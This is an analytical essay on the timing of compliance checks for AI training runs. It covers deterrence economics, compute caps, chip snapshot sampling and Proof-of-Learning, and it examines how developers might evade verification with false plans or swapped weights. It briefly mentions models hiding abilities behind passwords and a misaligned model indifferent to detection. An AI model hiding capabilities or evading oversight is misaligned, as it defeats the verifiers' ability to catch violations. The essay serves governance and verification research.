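# When to check AI training runs for compliance, and why developers may prefer late checks

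## What is checked in a training run, and at which moments

Verification of AI training means finding out whether a developer, the company or state that trains a model, has followed the rules on how it may train it. The verifier may be a regulator, a foreign state, an international body or an outside evaluator. It can examine the developer's plans before training starts, the computation during training, the records after training ends, or the finished model shortly before release. Even if the rule is the same in every case, the timing affects whether the verifier catches a violation, what anyone can still do about it, and whether a developer gains by finishing first.

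In the debate about when to check training runs, "post-training verification" means a check after the whole run has ended, including tuning. Developers use "post-training" for the tuning stage that follows a model's main training, so "post-run check" is a less ambiguous name.

### The training run

The models at issue are neural networks, whose behavior depends on their weights, often many billions of numbers. To train a network, the developer repeatedly passes a batch of data through it, computes how far the output is from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A training run is one continuous series of these adjustments, from the first to the last.

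The developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, partly so that training can resume after a hardware failure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure roughly every thirty minutes. Checkpoints also help a verifier, because anyone who has a checkpoint, the data that came next and the settings can repeat the following stretch of training and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The record that makes this possible is called the training transcript.

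Training at the frontier ties up a great many chips for a long time. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, define large-scale AI development as the use of thousands of high-end AI chips over multiple months. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model of 2024, on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The total work, or compute, is a count of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of the kind that chips perform on decimal numbers. There are two common ways to estimate it. One starts from the hardware:

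compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × duration × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips really reach, typically 20% to 60% for language models. The other starts from the model:

compute ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text. The six is the sum of about two operations per weight to process each token and about four to work out the correction. Erben and colleagues report that the two estimates usually agree, and at worst differ by a factor of about two.

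Most of the compute has traditionally gone into pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In the tuning stage that follows, the developer may train the model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, a scoring method rates them, and updates make the better-rated ones more likely. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on examples used only about 1% as much compute as pretraining for Llama 3.1 405B, while the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the budget for its R1 model on tuning. According to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on the international scientific report of that name, capability gains increasingly come from tuning. A verifier who checked only pretraining would therefore miss a growing part of the run.

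### Four kinds of rule

A cap on compute forbids any run above a stated number of FLOP. The EU AI Act instead sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities and the developer must notify the Commission. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶. Both kinds of rule require someone to decide which operations count, and this can matter more than how precisely they are counted. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and about 10¹¹ to learn from it. Excluding the search would shrink the total by a factor of several hundred. Erben and colleagues would count it because it produced training material that depended on the state of that particular model.

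A data ban forbids training on certain material, such as data on weapons. The verifier can inspect the dataset, or wait and look for traces of the material in the model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) points out that later evaluations can test for abilities the model could only have learned from the forbidden material. It adds that a model could still hide an ability until someone enters a password.

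A limit on methods restricts the training code, meaning the network's design, the learning algorithm and its settings. It might require a particular safeguard in training or rule out a technique. A verifier cannot simply redo the run and compare the final weights. *SciCheck* (2026), a proposal for checking the integrity of training, explains that two honest runs of the same procedure from different random starting points end with different and equally valid weights. It therefore checks whether a run looks like a genuine run of the declared procedure, rather than whether it produced the right result.

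A capability limit restricts what a model can do, for example by setting a maximum score on a test of how much the model would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Nobody can run that test until there is a model, or at least a checkpoint.

Baker and colleagues observe that much of the verification problem is the same whichever rule applies, since the verifier must first identify which models, data and code the developer used and can then run the desired tests on them. But the rules differ in how early a verifier has anything to test. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that mechanisms tied only to training compute will need their thresholds adjusted continually and must eventually be supplemented by evaluations of capabilities or outputs, partly because models far below the thresholds can also be dangerous. If that is right, regulators will rely more on rules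 about capabilities or outputs, which a verifier can only check late.

### From the rule to the penalty

Harack and colleagues place checking within a sequence of four moments: the developer applies the rule; the developer gives the verifier a commitment about what it did; the verifier becomes able to check the claim; and enforcement follows if needed. A commitment, in the cryptographic sense, is a short fingerprint computed from a record. It reveals nothing useful about the content, but any later change to the record would produce a different fingerprint.

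*OVIG* (2026) describes a protocol for a customer who pays someone else to train a model. The customer publishes the full task. The provider trains the model, keeps the evidence, and after the run posts commitments to the training record and the final weights. A committee then replays randomly chosen parts of the run, and the provider gets paid only if every sampled part passes. The random choice comes after the commitments, so the provider cannot fix only the parts that the committee will replay. In *SciCheck*, the developer posts a blueprint with the dataset, network design and procedure before training begins.

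Committing early is therefore compatible with checking late. A developer that commits to its records on day 50 of a run cannot replace them with a more flattering set on day 130. The check is still necessary because the commitment does not show that the records were true or complete.

The gaps between the four moments have technical and political causes. Checking computations as they happen may be infeasible at scale, or both sides may prefer to move the check from the developer's machines to a specialised facility they both trust. Harack and colleagues expect the verifier to want short delays, because the developer could break the rule unnoticed during a delay. They expect the developer often to want longer delays, because holding compliance data in escrow for a while eases its security concerns. The developer may also have less legitimate reasons for wanting a delay. Harack and colleagues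 add that both sides might want a tight schedule, because frequent checks can make cooperation more robust. Licensing moves the check to before the computation.

### Rule timing and scrutiny timing

Compliance with a rule about the start of training can be checked later. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) distinguishes rule timing, the stage of development or deployment that a rule governs, from scrutiny timing, the stage at which someone assesses compliance with it. The paper uses three stages: before training, between training and deployment, and after deployment. Scrutiny can come at the rule's own stage or later, but not earlier, so six of the nine conceivable pairings are possible.

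Their running example is a restriction on inputs, such as a ban on using protected characteristics in a credit-scoring model. The rule governs the stage before training, but a regulator could check it at that stage as a condition for a licence, before deployment through a conformity assessment, or only after someone complains that the deployed model treated a minority unfairly. A rule on how well a model fits its training data, by contrast, can't be checked until the data and the model exist. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes a compliance tool for the EU AI Act that checks each policy at the stage it governs, evaluating policies on data before training and policies on the model after it.

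The middle stage is too coarse for a run that lasts months. Gillis and colleagues let it cover both development and the interval before deployment, so an inspection in the second week of training and one just before release fall under the same heading. A finer division separates pre-run, in-run, post-run, and pre-release checks, the last being a post-run check with a deadline. Even this division requires a run to have a clear start and end. Erben and colleagues warn that developers may move towards updating their models continuously, and a rule that refers to the end of the run would then need a different reference point.

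### A run of 100 days

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans a 100-day run at a constant rate, for a total of 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The cap is 10²⁶ FLOP. Each day adds 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the run reaches the cap on day 40. This rate would require about 72,000 H100-class chips, each with a peak speed near 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation.

| Day | Compute so far (FLOP) | Share of the cap | State of the run |
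|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | about to start |
| 30 | 0.75 × 10²⁶ | 75% | compliant so far |
| 40 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 100% | reaches the cap |
| 50 | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | 125% | in violation, half done |
| 100 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 250% | ends |
| 130 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 250% | over for 30 days |

On day 0 a verifier could know the plan. Erben and colleagues traced what developers know at each step towards a large run, and found that in the last days or two weeks before the start, developers have finalised the configuration, committed the chips and can estimate the total compute with high confidence. If the developer shares the true figures, the verifier can calculate that the run would use two and a half times the cap. This is still a forecast, because the developer has broken no rule yet and might stop on day 39. The developer might also submit a false plan. It could declare a 38-day run on the same chips,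 which would total 0.95 × 10²⁶ FLOP and be legal, and on day 0 the verifier could not tell that run from the first 38 days of the longer one.

On day 30 the run is compliant by a correct count of its compute, though a verifier who also knows the rate of use can work out that it will reach the limit in ten more days. Everything observable is still consistent with the declared plan of 38 days. Other kinds of rule are already easier to check, because the run has produced checkpoints and a month of records. The verifier can use these to test whether the developer used the data and methods it declared, and to test the capabilities of the unfinished model.

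If the verifier learns of the violation on day 50, the detection delay (the time from the violation to the verifier learning of it) is ten days, and about 83% of the compute that would go beyond the cap has not yet been used (1.25 × 10²⁶ of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP). But the run is only 25% over the cap so far, and an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two would not prove that. The false plan is easier to expose, because under that plan the chips should have fallen idle or moved to other work twelve days earlier.

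On day 130 the verifier can have the exact total, the complete transcript and the final weights to test, but the detection delay is now 90 days. Erben and colleagues compare possible moments for notifying a regulator in a table, where they list the completion of training as perfectly accurate but too late for prevention. Whether it is too late depends on what the developer has done with the model in the 30 days since the run ended, and on what harm the cap was meant to prevent.

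There are roughly three views on when to check. The first is that checks should come after the run, when the records are complete and the verifier doesn't need access to work in progress. The second is that they should come before and during the run, while it can still be stopped. The third is that the decisive check should come between the end of the run and release, and Gillis, Nelson and Spiess make an economic argument for checking at this stage. Their proponents disagree partly about two factual questions: how early a verifier can see a violation, and how late a check can come and still prevent harm. They also disagree about whether the developer should know the date of the check in advance, which matters most if the developer would gain from finishing the run first.

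## Why a developer may want the run to finish before the check

A developer that breaks a training rule usually gains little until it has a model it can use. If the verifier catches the violation after that point, the developer may already have earned part of the gain. If the verifier catches it earlier, the developer may lose the model. The economic theory of law enforcement gives a way to quantify this difference. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) traces the theory's central idea to a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker. The idea is that catching every offender costs too much, so the authority catches only some of them and sets a higher penalty to compensate. A risk-neutral person then breaks the rule if the gain is at least the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it.

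A developer penalized for a training run may have to pay a fine and may also lose some of the model's value. The timing of the check mainly affects how much of that value the developer loses.

### A check after the run

The calculation needs six quantities:

- V is the value of the model that breaks the rule.
- V₀ is the value of the model the developer could have trained within the rule.
- C is the cost of the run, which for simplicity is the same in both cases.
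- p is the chance that the verifier catches a violation.
- F is the fine.
- r is the retained value, the share of V that the developer keeps even after the verifier catches it.

A compliant developer ends up with V₀ − C. A violator ends up with V − C if nobody notices, and with rV − F − C if the verifier catches it. The check deters the violation if the violator's expected result is no better than the compliant one. The cost C appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

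p(F + (1 − r)V) ≥ V − V₀

The right-hand side is the gain from violating, and the left-hand side is the expected loss.

In an invented case, the violating model is worth $1,000 million, the compliant one is worth $700 million, and the run costs $200 million. The developer therefore gains $300 million by violating. If the violation is detected, the developer keeps 80% of the model's value (r = 0.8), so it loses $200 million plus the fine, F. If a post-run check has a 60% chance of finding the violation, deterring it requires 0.6 × (F + 200) ≥ 300, with F in millions of dollars, so the fine must be at least $300 million.

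Without a fine, even a perfect post-run check would not deter the developer here, because it would lose $200 million for a gain of $300 million. Detection alone deters only if the value the developer keeps from the illegal model, rV, is no more than the value of the legal one, V₀. Here, r would have to be 0.7 or lower. Each additional ten percentage points of retained value adds $100 million to the necessary fine, whatever the chance of detection.

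### A check during the run

Now suppose the verifier checks after a fraction t of the run and can stop it. A developer that has to stop has spent tC, pays the fine and gets no model. The check deters if

(1 − p)(V − C) − p(tC + F) ≤ V₀ − C

Evidence halfway through the run is likely to be weaker, so suppose p is only 0.3. With t = 0.5, the condition becomes 0.7 × 800 − 0.3 × (100 + F) ≤ 500, and a fine of $100 million is enough. The halfway check is half as likely to find the violation as the post-run check, but it requires only a third of the fine. If p were also 0.3 for the post-run check, the fine would have to be $800 million.

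The reason is easier to see if the condition is rearranged:

p(F + V − (1 − t)C) ≥ V − V₀

A developer that has to stop halfway through a run loses a model worth $1 billion but saves the $100 million it had not yet spent, so it loses $900 million before any fine. If the check came after the run, it would lose $200 million.

In this model, a late check deters slightly better than an early one with the same chance of detection, because the developer has spent more on the run. Stopping the run on day 99 of 100 would cost the developer $998 million. Deterrence drops once the run ends, because the developer then has a finished model it can keep using, so a violator has a reason to finish before the check. But a checkpoint from day 99 is nearly the finished model, so this result holds only if stopping the run also prevents the developer from using its checkpoints.

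The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that a developer cannot start again after the verifier stops it. If it can train a compliant model afterwards at full cost, detection leaves it with V₀ − C − tC − F, and the condition changes to

p(tC + F) ≥ (1 − p)(V − V₀)

The necessary fine then rises from $100 million to $600 million, twice the fine needed with a post-run check. Delay can replace part of the fine. If finishing late makes the compliant model worth $300 million less, a $300 million fine is enough, the same as with a post-run check. But a developer that exceeds a compute cap may not have to start over, because the checkpoint it saved just before the cap is a compliant model, although it may be worth less than one planned for that budget from the start. The case for in-run checks therefore depends partly on what a developer may do after the verifier stops the run.

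### Limits of the fine

In theory, a large enough fine solves the problem whenever the check happens, but Kaplow and Shavell cap the penalty at a maximum, which they suggest interpreting as everything the offender owns. When the developer is a state, there may be no ordinary fine. Harack and colleagues list diplomatic action, sanctions and war as the means of enforcing international agreements, and F then stands for whatever harm these would do to the violator.

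The calculation also assumes that the developer is a single actor that knows p and F. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, list imperfect knowledge of both as a complication of the basic theory. Within a company, the people who decide to violate may not bear the penalty. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), who study corporate misconduct that is profitable and weakly deterred, find that managers' pay contracts often undermine enforcement, whether it targets the company or the managers.

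The chance of detection may also depend on the fine. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model one AI system that solves tasks and another that audits it at a cost. Heavier penalties make the solving system behave better, but they also weaken the auditing system's incentive to check, because there is less to find. This is only an analogy, since developers and regulators are not AI systems under training, but the same arithmetic applies. If the fine after the run rose from $300 million to $800 million, a verifier could let its chance of detection fall from 60% to 30% and the developer would still face the same expected loss.

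### How retained value grows with delay

The 100-day run crosses its compute cap on day 40, so a check on day 130 comes 90 days after the violation. For the first 60 of those days, the developer has only an unfinished model. Retained value grows mainly during the last 30, when the developer can sell the finished model, use it for its own work or train other models with it.

A simple formula shows the effect. Suppose the model's advantage lasts L days and brings in value evenly over that time. After d days of use, the developer has earned the fraction d/L. Suppose it also keeps half of the remainder, because some customers, know-how and successor models survive the penalty. Then

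r = d/L + ½(1 − d/L)

On the day the run ends, r is 0.5, and it rises every day until the advantage is gone. The 0.5 is an assumption. The real cases of retained value that bear on it are part of the question of how late a check can come.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has published a possible value for L. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score. In 2026, Epoch measured how long each model had held the highest score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. The next 17 models to lead, up to June 2026, did so for a median of about seven weeks. A delay of 30 days uses up about three-fifths of such a lead, so the formula gives an r of about 0.81, close to the 0.8 in the invented case. With a 60% chance of detection, each day's delay adds about $10 million to the necessary fine.

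Seven weeks is probably too short for this purpose. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and the latest lead was still running when the data ended. It also measures how long each model leads, while the incentive depends on how long the developer stays ahead. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before OpenAI's o1 overtook it and led for another 98. GPT-5's lead ended after 61 days when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scored less than half a point higher. Epoch AI separately estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that gap amounts to less than two weeks of progress. A model can also keep earning money long after it loses first place.

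Two longer periods may be better guides in some cases. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares the best closed models with the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This four-month lag is roughly how long a developer has before outsiders can get similar capabilities without buying from it. For rival states, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

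| How long the advantage lasts | Share used up after 30 days | Retained value r | Fine needed if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks (median time at the top) | 61% | 0.81 | $306 million |
| Four months (lag of open-weight models) | 25% | 0.62 | $123 million |
| Seven months (average lag of Chinese models) | 14% | 0.57 | $70 million |

The table is based on the other numbers from the invented case and on the assumption that the developer starts using the model the day the run ends. A month's delay matters a great deal if the advantage is short, but much less if it lasts most of a year.

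A later check may still deter better if it is much more likely to find the violation. For a developer with a seven-week advantage, moving the check from the last day of the run to 30 days later cuts the loss of model value from $500 million to about $194 million. To make up for this, the chance of detection would have to be about 2.6 times as high if there is no fine, but only about a quarter higher if the fine is $1,000 million. Waiting for better evidence therefore makes more sense when the verifier can impose a large fine than when the main penalty is losing the model.

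### Honest reasons for wanting a later check

A compliant developer may also prefer a late check, and the best documented reason is secrecy. Harack and colleagues write that highly credible verification needs a fairly continuous flow of information, and that each flow gives attackers another way in. For example, measuring a chip's power use a thousand times a second can leak data even from hardware that keeps its computations confidential, although averaged readings don't carry the same risk. They also cite a RAND Corporation report that found few institutions, if any, can realistically withstand sustained attacks by the most capable attackers.

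Delay helps a developer because its secrets lose value with age. If rivals overtake a leading model within seven weeks, details of how the developer trained it will be less useful to them a month after the run than during it. Fast progress therefore makes delay valuable to an honest developer as well as profitable for a violator, so a verifier can't conclude much from a developer's request for a late check.

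The verifier can learn more from what kind of delay the developer will accept. Harack and colleagues describe cryptographic escrow, in which the developer commits to its records early and discloses them later. The interval can be long at first and shorten as the parties gain confidence. They warn that a lie in the escrow could go undiscovered until much later unless the verifier has some of it opened, ideally at random or where it has suspicions. An honest developer that worries only about secrecy should find these terms fairly easy to accept. A developer that wants time to profit from a violation has more to lose from them, though it may still accept if it thinks it can falsify the records.

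An honest developer may also want to avoid interrupting the run. In the invented case the run costs $2 million a day, so a three-day pause for an inspection would waste $6 million if the chips stood idle. If the compliant model would earn its $700 million evenly over a seven-week lead, and rivals would catch up on the same date regardless, each day of delay would cost about another $14 million, bringing the total to about $49 million. But large runs already have to resume from checkpoints after hardware failures, so a short stop is not technically unusual, and an inspection that only copied a checkpoint might not require one.

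Early measurements can also be wrong, which affects compliant developers directly. Kaplow and Shavell show that mistakes in both directions weaken deterrence, because they reduce both the expected penalty for violating and the benefit of complying. If the halfway check would wrongly stop 5% of compliant runs and fine their developers, the fine needed to deter violations rises from $100 million to $240 million. A developer that intends to comply would then lose an average of $42 million to false alarms, so it has good reason to ask the verifier to wait for better evidence, or at least not to stop a run based on one early measurement.

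### What early confession changes

The verifier may not need to find the violation if the developer reports it. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, an offender who confesses pays a smaller, certain penalty, and the authority examines a random sample of everyone else. An offender who cares only about the expected penalty will confess if the smaller penalty is no higher than the full penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If the authority sets the smaller penalty at exactly that level, just as many people break the rule as before, but the authority need not examine those who confess. Suppose 20 out of 100 developers violate the rule and confess, and the verifier examines 60% of the rest. Confessions reduce the number of examinations from 60 to 48. Few developers train models at the frontier, so this saving alone would be modest.

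A more important benefit may be earlier repair of the damage. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) studies violations of environmental law where cleaning up is still worthwhile afterwards. Firms that do not report their violations clean up only if the authority catches them, so self-reporting has an advantage beyond the savings on enforcement. For a training run, cleaning up might mean stopping the run, deleting the offending checkpoints or retraining without the forbidden data. These steps achieve more before the developer uses or releases the model.

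But confessing has to be worthwhile for the developer, which depends on what it is allowed to keep. Suppose a violator in the invented case is halfway through the run and expects a post-run check with a 60% chance of detection, a $300 million fine and a retained value of 0.8. If it doesn't confess, its expected result from that point is $600 million, after paying the remaining $100 million for the run.

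If the developer could confess and keep the violating model, it would pay up to $300 million for that right. The penalty would then work like a price, and Kaplow and Shavell interpret the confessor's payment as a tax on the harmful act. A tax makes sense when society is willing to accept the harm at that price, so it makes less sense for a rule meant to prevent a dangerous model from existing at all.

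Suppose the developer has to give up the violating model but can fall back on a compliant checkpoint worth $700 million. Half-way through the run, it will confess if the penalty is no more than $100 million. By the end, it has spent the remaining $100 million and silence is also worth $700 million, so it will not confess for any positive penalty. If it instead has to train a compliant model from the beginning, confessing half-way leaves it with $500 million before any penalty, so silence is better even if the verifier offers a full amnesty. Early confession is therefore worthwhile mainly when the developer can save a compliant model from the work it has already done, or when it expects a severe penalty for staying silent. With a fine of $800 million after the run, for example, even a developer that had to start again would accept a penalty of up to $200 million for confessing half-way.

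The discount for self-reporting should also depend on how much evidence the verifier already has. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that someone who confesses should receive a large reduction if the police have little evidence, but only a small one if they already have substantial evidence. For a training run, this would favour a discount that shrinks as records accumulate. They add that confessions may save no effort where officers have to watch everyone anyway, as at a roadside. Continuous monitoring of a run is similar, so self-reporting may save more inspection effort when checks happen after the run.

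Too large a discount would encourage violations. If a developer could keep its violating model for a penalty of $100 million, it would end up with $700 million after paying for the run, compared with $500 million for complying. Admati and colleagues show that lower penalties for companies that report themselves or set up compliance programmes can increase social harm by making misconduct more profitable. Some violators will stay silent even if the discount is right. Kaplow and Shavell mention offenders who underestimate the risk and those who know they are unlikely to be caught. Others do not realise they have broken a rule, which is quite possible for a developer when the parties disagree about which operations count towards a compute cap.

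### What AI developers have actually done

The closest documented cases involve personal data. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) names two companies, the photo app maker Everalbum and the facial recognition company Clearview AI, that kept personal data after people had explicitly asked them to delete it. The paper describes such non-compliance as widespread and argues that it happens because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer has removed the influence of someone's data from a trained model, and because removing it makes the model less accurate and therefore less profitable. This supports the idea that companies may keep a valuable asset when the chance of detection is low, but it does not show that either company hurried to finish a training run before an inspection.

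The rest of the paper models what would happen under audits. The auditor runs several tests on a trained model, and if the model fails any of them, the auditor fines the developer and orders it to remove the data properly. The order reduces what the developer keeps after detection, so its effect is in the same direction as that of a lower r. In the model, the auditor may be able to inspect less as deletion requests increase, because developers respond with weaker removal that is easier to detect. Lin and colleagues say this is consistent with recent reductions in auditing in China, but the match is only suggestive, since regulators could have cut back for other reasons.

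Researchers have had little opportunity to observe the predicted behaviour under compute caps and similar limits, at least between states. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify an agreement to regulate data-centre computations if they implemented it today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Their example of how companies adapt to AI rules is Nvidia, which built several new kinds of chip specifically for the Chinese market after the United States limited what it could sell to China. This differs from the predicted behaviour because Nvidia changed its products to fit the rule instead of breaking it and hoping the check would come too late.

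## The case for checking after the run

If the hardware records a trace of the computation as it happens, and the developer cannot alter that trace later, then evidence of a violation on day 50 is just as good on day 130. A developer that needs to look compliant therefore has a strong reason to follow the rule, even with no inspector present during the run. Checking after the run also lets the developer reveal less, because the verifier never sees work in progress, and the developer's chips can keep running almost without interruption.

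*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) presents a similar design. The paper estimates how many chips a verifier would have to inspect to find training runs at least as large as that of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model.

### The covert adversary

The design assumes that a developer may gain from breaking a training rule, but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. Shavit is applying the idea of a covert adversary, which the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell defined in 2007 as a party that is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. On their definition, a protocol is secure against such a party if the honest side has at least a fixed probability, called the deterrence factor, of detecting any attempt to cheat. Some attempts may therefore still succeed.

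The verifier's job is much easier if the violator needs to stay hidden. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) also assumes this in its proposal for checking AI computations between rival states. Cankaya argues that an openly hostile attacker can try as often as it likes, but a covert one loses the first time it is detected, so random sampling only has to catch one instance. Repeated inspections also make detection more likely. If each month's inspections have a 17% chance of exposing a violation, a year of them has a chance of about 90%.

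The assumption is reasonable for a company that faces civil and criminal penalties, or for a state that benefits from an agreement as long as the other parties believe it complies. Shavit cites the START treaties as a precedent. Russia let US inspectors examine its missiles at random in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. Refusing an inspection would not help a violator much, since the verifier could treat the refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

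Relying on a post-run check is less reasonable when a developer expects the finished model to be worth more than everything it would lose if caught, because the threat of exposure then fails to deter it. A reader commenting on Cankaya's draft raised another exception: the AI system itself may misbehave while its developer complies, and a misaligned model may not care what happens after someone catches it.

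### Snapshots, hashes and inspections

A large network does not fit into one chip's memory, so each chip in a cluster holds a part of the weights, called a shard, which contains millions or billions of values. In the first step of Shavit's design, each chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware, briefly freezes the chip at random moments and copies its shard to the developer's own storage. If the developer could predict these moments, it could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot. The firmware also computes a hash of the shard, a fingerprint that serves as a commitment, and stores it in memory that only the firmware can write to.

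The developer then reports the hashes to the verifier, along with hashes of the training transcript behind each snapshot. To check that nothing is missing, the verifier picks chips at random from a register of all the developer's chips and inspects them at the data centre or a neutral site. The inspector checks the serial number, which shows that the developer still has the chip, reads the stored hashes, and looks for signs of tampering. Physical inspection is necessary because someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its software protections, but most such attacks damage the chip in ways that would be very hard to hide.

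The register would track each chip from the factory to its owner. Shavit considers this feasible because fewer than two dozen plants could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. But hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use by then, many without the necessary security features. Some chips would also have to be exempt because firmware cannot easily distinguish AI training from other workloads, such as climate modelling. The guarantee therefore covers only the chips that the developer lets the verifier monitor.

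The verifier does not need to inspect every chip, because one snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose it. The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)))] × (T_m / T)

The symbols are:

- s is the number of chips the verifier inspects in each monitoring period.
- p is the chance of detection the verifier wants.
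- H is the compute threshold in FLOP, above which a run counts as large-scale.
- a is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day.
- T is the length in days of the part of the run beyond the threshold.
- C is the number of chips the developer owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.
- T_m is the length of a monitoring period in days, and also the longest the verifier is prepared to wait after the run ends.
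- e is the base of the natural logarithm, about 2.718.

The developer needs at least H/(aT) chips to do H FLOP in T days, so H/(aTC) is the share of its chips that take part. The term with e is the chance that a participating chip has logged at least one snapshot during a monitoring period. The product of the two is the chance that one random inspection finds incriminating evidence. The logarithms convert that chance into the number of inspections needed for a detection chance of p, and T_m/T spreads that number over the monitoring periods.

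In one of Shavit's examples, a developer with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips carries out a training run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average. If the developer spread the run over a year, it would occupy only 314 chips, so a random inspection would have about a 0.3% chance of finding a snapshot from it. For a 90% chance of detection, the verifier would need to make 771 inspections a year, or about 63 in each 30-day period. This result follows from T = 365 and T_m = 30 in Shavit's formula, although the table's caption mislabels the 30 days as T.

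The 90% chance of detection applies to the run as a whole. A single month's 63 inspections would have only a 17% chance of finding the violation. Snapshots from the first H FLOP don't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped at the threshold. The guarantee therefore covers only a developer that continues to at least 2H, here about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To get the same guarantee for a developer that stops at H, a verifier has to halve the threshold in the formula, which roughly doubles the inspections. Shavit thinks that missing an overshoot of less than a factor of two may not matter much, because models improve at best logarithmically with compute. He also finds that using fewer chips for longer lowers a violator's chance of being detected by less than 5%.

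The same formula gives the price of learning about a violation sooner:

| What the verifier wants | T_m (days) | Snapshots per chip per day | Threshold (FLOP) | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within 30 days of the end | 30 | 0.1 | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 |
| Detection within a week | 7 | 0.1 | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | about 1,460 |
| Detection within a week, with more snapshots | 7 | 1 | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | about 730 |
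| An alert before the run is complete | 30 | 0.1 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | about 3,100 |

Shortening the period to a week nearly doubles the number of inspections, because half the chips would not log a snapshot in that time. This estimate is probably too high for a long run, because the formula ignores hashes from earlier weeks, which stay on the chip. In the last row, the verifier uses a quarter of the real threshold and should notice the run within 30 days of when it reaches half of H. The run is still legal at that point, so the verifier would only learn from the snapshot which run to watch.

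None of these numbers is large. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so about three people could carry out 3,100 inspections. States might also hide a run by spreading it over several companies, and the verifier would then have to sample all the world's chips together. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, finding a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232,000 inspections a year, or the work of 232 inspectors. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

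More frequent snapshots could be a greater burden than more inspections. In the hypothetical 100-day run, about 72,000 chips work on the same model. If each chip took one snapshot every ten days, a chip would freeze about every 12 seconds. At one a day, it would happen every 1.2 seconds. The other chips might have to wait each time. But a run this large would have little need for frequent snapshots. By day 50, ten days after the run has crossed its cap, about 63% of the participating chips would have logged an incriminating snapshot even at one snapshot every ten days. If the developer owns 100,000 chips, four random inspections would then have a 91% chance of including at least one of those chips.

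Sampling chips is therefore no reason to wait until the run is over. Finding out what a snapshot came from is the difficult part, and it is also where early disclosure could harm the developer most.

### From a snapshot to a training transcript

A verifier cannot determine from a shard alone whether the training run followed the rules, so the developer has to supply the training transcript that explains how the shard was produced. Shavit argues that the settings, including the random seed, and the sequence of data almost completely determine the shard. He also argues that a shard can take so many possible values that a developer would find it very hard to construct a different, legitimate-looking transcript that leads to the same one. He presents this as plausible but does not prove it.

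The verifier cannot simply repeat the whole run. It would cost as much as the original, and small differences in how the hardware computes would make the two runs drift apart. Proof-of-Learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a way to prove who trained a model, avoids both problems by repeating only samples. The verifier chooses pairs of checkpoints, W_i and W_(i+k), that are k training steps apart. It starts from W_i, applies the recorded data for those k steps, and gets its own result, W′_(i+k). It accepts the segment if

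‖W_(i+k) − W′_(i+k)‖ < ε

The left-hand side is the distance between the recorded weights and the recomputed ones, and ε is a small tolerance for hardware noise.

The share of the run that a checker must repeat depends on how many segments the checkpoints divide it into. If a developer had forged 1% of the segments, and every forged segment failed the test, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Those checks would repeat 30% of a run divided into 1,000 segments, but only 1% of a run divided into 30,000. To divide a 100-day run into 30,000 segments, the developer would have to save a checkpoint about every five minutes. At two terabytes each, the checkpoints would take up 60 petabytes.

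Proof-of-Training-Data, which Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed in 2023, addresses the question a regulator is more likely to ask, which is whether a given set of training data produced a given set of weights. It is meant to let a developer convince a verifier that it did.

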